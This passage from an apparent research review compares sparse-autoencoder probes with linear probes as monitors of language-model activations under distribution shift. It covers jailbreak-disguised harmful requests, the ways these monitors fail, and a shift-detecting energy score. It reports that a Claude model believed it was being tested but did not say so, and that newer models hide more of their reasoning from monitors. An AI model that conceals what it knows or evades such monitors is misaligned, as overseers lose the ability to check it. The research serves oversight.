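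One advantage of SAE probes is that a person can read and edit them. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" after a shift to another language. Among the eight features that best separated the training examples, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials used in scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank such features by relevance, then dropped the less relevant ones. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on the test of logical inference. On a third task, recognizing politicians, they describe a change of 0.077 as an increase, but their conclusion that the probe needed all eight features implies a decrease. The language model also had information about the shift when it ranked the features, so an overseer who hasn't foreseen the shift would have a harder time choosing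 which ones to drop.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to an overseer's needs. They trained probes to detect harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. To test the probes under distribution shift, they used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent alterations that were absent from training.

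The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on shifted data. No single SAE feature separated even the training examples well. Probes with more SAE features did almost perfectly on familiar data, but their scores fell more than the ordinary probe's on shifted data, contrary to the team's expectations. Because the ordinary probe still worked, the information must have been present in the model's activations, and the SAE probes failed to extract it.

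The ordinary probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement, so this test could not have shown a clear win for SAEs. The SAEs also helped the ordinary probe indirectly. While inspecting an early version of the data, Smith and colleagues noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned to rely on question marks and generalized worse. However, Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets, so finding them doesn't necessarily require an SAE.

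### Uneven transfer between kinds of question

Ordinary probes don't always transfer well either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tried to detect whether a question was answerable, using another instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. They trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them. In a late layer, the best single SAE features reached about 0.8 accuracy on new SQuAD questions, compared with 0.9 for a linear probe.

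Results on the other datasets were mixed. Both the linear probe and the SAE features could tell whether a set of equations defined every variable needed for the final one. On another set of passages and questions, a few of the best SAE features matched the linear probe. On yes-or-no questions, the SAE features did badly. On questions about the age of a named person, who might or might not be famous, the linear probe did badly and a few SAE features did considerably better. Training on the yes-or-no questions instead of SQuAD could make transfer much worse for both methods.

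Linear probes trained on different samples of SQuAD pointed in nearly the same direction, so sampling alone does not explain why they transferred unevenly. An overseer who retrained a probe several times and got nearly the same direction each time would learn little about whether it would work on other data.

Heindrich and colleagues also found SAE features that worked well on the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but that a search using SQuAD examples had missed. They conclude that the usual search can fail even when good features exist. But finding those features required examples from the new datasets, and an overseer would not have such examples for an unexpected shift. A good feature for each dataset is also weaker evidence than one feature that works for all of them. Recognizing a celebrity depends on what the model learned in training, while answering a SQuAD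 question depends on what the passage contains, so the model may have no general feature for "answerable". Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

### Combinations missing from the training data

A probe that makes no errors in training can fail on new combinations of familiar features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains why using an example with three features stored in two dimensions, where at most two features are active at once.

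To put numbers on the idea, suppose the features stand for viruses, laboratories and verse, and their directions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ lie 120 degrees apart, so that they add up to zero. The training text mixes viruses with laboratories, and laboratories with verse, but never viruses with verse. An overseer wants an alarm whenever the virus feature is stronger than 0.5. To be right for every mixture of viruses and laboratories, a linear probe *w* has to respond to viruses and ignore laboratories. This fixes its response to verse:

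$$w\cdot f_1 = 1, \qquad w\cdot f_2 = 0, \qquad w\cdot f_3 = -(w\cdot f_1 + w\cdot f_2) = -1$$

If $a_1$ and $a_3$ are the strengths of the virus and verse features, the probe's reading is therefore $a_1 - a_3$. That causes no trouble in training, where verse never appears with viruses:

| Text | Virus feature | Probe's reading | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses 0.9, laboratories 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes, correctly |
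| Laboratories 0.9, verse 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | No, correctly |
| Viruses 0.9, verse 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | No, wrongly |

If the strengths of both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the virus poems it should flag. The model still has the information. As long as strengths can't be negative and at most two features are active, only one combination fits the activity produced by the virus poem, so a search would recover the strengths 0.9 and 0.6.

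An SAE can make the same mistake. Its encoder computes each feature from one weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so a virus feature that is exactly right on the training mixtures would also activate at 0.3 on the poem. A monitor could instead search each input separately for the few features that best explain it, which takes longer but does not depend on which features appeared together in training.

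The introduction to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* describes the encoder as brittle, but in the experiments most of the failure came from the dictionary, the SAE's list of feature directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues built artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features and held back certain combinations. With the true directions, a separate search for each input led to about 97 percent accuracy on the unseen combinations, regardless of the number of features. Replacing only an SAE's encoder with this search, while keeping its learned directions, did not meaningfully improve recovery because many of those directions were wrong.

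An older method, which alternates between searching for the active features and adjusting their directions, did better on small problems. With up to 500 features, it reached 92 percent accuracy on the unseen combinations, against 83 percent for a linear probe. With thousands of features, it also learned poor directions and fell behind the linear probe. Sparse features themselves were therefore not the obstacle in these experiments, but nobody has a reliable way to learn the right ones at scale.

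This problem is relevant to real models because of their size. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if a model has a million concepts and 100 are active at once, a search could recover them from about 920 dimensions, while linear readings would need about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions, which by these estimates is enough for a search but too few for linear readings. The estimates leave out constant factors.

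The evidence from real models is much more limited. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the older method averaged 95.8 percent, the linear probe 95.6 percent and an SAE 94.6 percent. None of these tasks tested combinations of concepts that were held out of training, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark for natural text that does. The near-perfect probe for harmful requests shows that linear probes can stay accurate under some large shifts, but it was tested on new jailbreaks, not new combinations of familiar concepts.

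### Poor fit as a warning signal

If SAEs describe unfamiliar inputs badly, the bad description can serve as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, turned this into an "energy score" for an activation *x*:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The left-hand term is the SAE's reconstruction error, divided by its typical value *s* on the SAE's training data. In the sum, $z_i$ is the strength of feature *i*, and $p_i$ is how often that feature is active in training. A feature active 1 percent of the time adds about 4.6 times its strength to the score, while one active half the time adds nothing. The score is high if the SAE reconstructs the input poorly or uses rare features to represent it. Suresh and colleagues used SAEs with no fixed limit on the number of active features,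 since a fixed limit would hide any increase in that number.

In one experiment, a small language model trained only on children's stories without typing errors was given stories with errors. When every word contained an error, nearly 30 percent more features were active in one layer than with clean text. The average energy score rose about 8 percent, from 527.9 to 568.7, when half the words contained an error. Scores for text with errors in a fifth of the words overlapped heavily with those for ordinary training text. The score is therefore better at showing that a collection of text has shifted than at judging a single mildly unusual input.

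The energy score also helped choose examples for further training. Suresh and colleagues sorted stories with errors into ten equal groups by energy score and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. Copies trained on stories above the 70th percentile ended with a loss more than 3 percent lower than the copy trained on the bottom tenth, and they reached that copy's final loss in two thirds as many steps. This held for the layer they studied most closely, but in some middle layers, stories with intermediate scores were the most useful.

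In Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, the researchers looked for features associated with successful jailbreaks. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active in successful attempts and 5.3 in failed ones. They then fine-tuned the model so that its features on successful jailbreaks resembled the average for failed ones. About 90 percent of the previously successful jailbreaks in a separate test set stopped working, while accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.09 points. The same method improved answers to questions about faulty speech transcripts by 8.9 points and about the clean versions by 7.9 points, so most of the 8.9-point gain was not specific to the shift.

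Suresh and colleagues point out that the energy score does not depend on whether any feature has a meaningful label. The score therefore supports using sparse features to detect shift, but not trusting what they appear to mean under shift. The labels of the extra features may even mislead a reader by suggesting content that the text does not contain. The extra features might reflect real confusion in the model, whose accuracy also falls when prompts contain errors, or the SAE might just be describing the model poorly. Overseers could distrust a probe whenever the score is high, but these experiments do not test whether a high score predicts that the probe is wrong.

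### Monitoring in practice

Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority partly because of the results on harmful requests. They saw many practical uses for linear probes as low-compute monitors of frontier models, and kept SAEs mainly for exploring data and investigating puzzling behavior. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the Google DeepMind team describes a wider move from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to solving practical safety problems with methods that measurably work.

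Anthropic has moved toward tools that describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation into a written description and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The system learns by reconstruction, as an SAE does, but uses text instead of a list of features. Text can express a combination such as "a poem about a virus" without a separate feature for each part.

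During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods. Such checks matter because the training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require descriptions to be true or easy to interpret. An auditor has time to check a few suspicious cases, but a monitor screening many live conversations needs descriptions that are reliable without a detailed check each time.

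Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully explain how models work to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One priority is detecting misaligned behavior that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning. Lindsey writes that monitors reading a model's activations have become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and because OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Overseers may therefore have to rely more on these monitors before knowing how reliable the monitors are. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes many monitoring techniques as new and their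 limits as poorly understood.

### Specialized features or poor extraction

SAE probes might fail under shift because a few specialized features are a fragile basis for a monitor, or because SAEs extract the wrong features. Smith and colleagues found evidence of poor extraction by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe could use everything the SAE had kept, so it did not depend on a handful of features. The table shows how much lower it scored than a probe on the original activations:

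| SAE | Training data | New data of the same kind | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The original SAE's loss on shifted data was about 27 times its loss on new data similar to the training data. The SAE had discarded information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but helped with unfamiliar ones. An overseer who checked it only on familiar data would have seen almost no problem.

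Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though the SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variation in the data. Kantamneni and his colleagues also caution in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is for practical tasks.

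Better extraction may still not be enough. Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a short list of features could not capture it adequately, even with a perfect dictionary. A feature with a clear meaning can also be a shortcut. The question-mark feature separated the training data well but had nothing to do with harm. A person can spot such a mistake more easily when the feature has a single meaning, but a training method can still choose it. A probe that relies on one feature also has no backup if the model represents the same concept differently in new text, just as the one-unit code had no backup when its unit failed.

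The evidence suggests that these monitors fail under distribution shift more because their features are poorly extracted than because they are specialized. The strongest support comes from the artificial data, where the true features worked on unseen combinations and the learned ones did not. But Barin-Pacela and colleagues defined the property they wanted to detect as the strength of a single feature, which is the most favorable case for a sparse monitor, and properties such as deception may not correspond so closely to one feature.

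A more direct test would avoid extraction by comparing a model trained to be specialized with a dense model of the same ability. Nobody appears to have done this under distribution shift. The weight-sparse transformers described earlier would be suitable because researchers have already trained dense models that predict code about equally well. On each model, researchers could use the same labeled examples to train two probes, one limited to a few units and one using all of them, to detect, for example, whether a line of code is inside a nested list. They could also train an SAE probe on the dense model for comparison.

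The shifted test might use much longer files, or comments in another language. The researchers would have to score the probes only on inputs where both models still handled the nested lists correctly. Otherwise they could mistake a failure of the model for a failure of the monitor. If the few-unit probe stayed accurate on the sparse model while the SAE probe failed on the dense one, the likelier explanation would be that the SAE had extracted the features poorly. If the few-unit probe failed on the sparse model while the probe on all its units stayed accurate, the weakness would be the reliance on a few specialized units.
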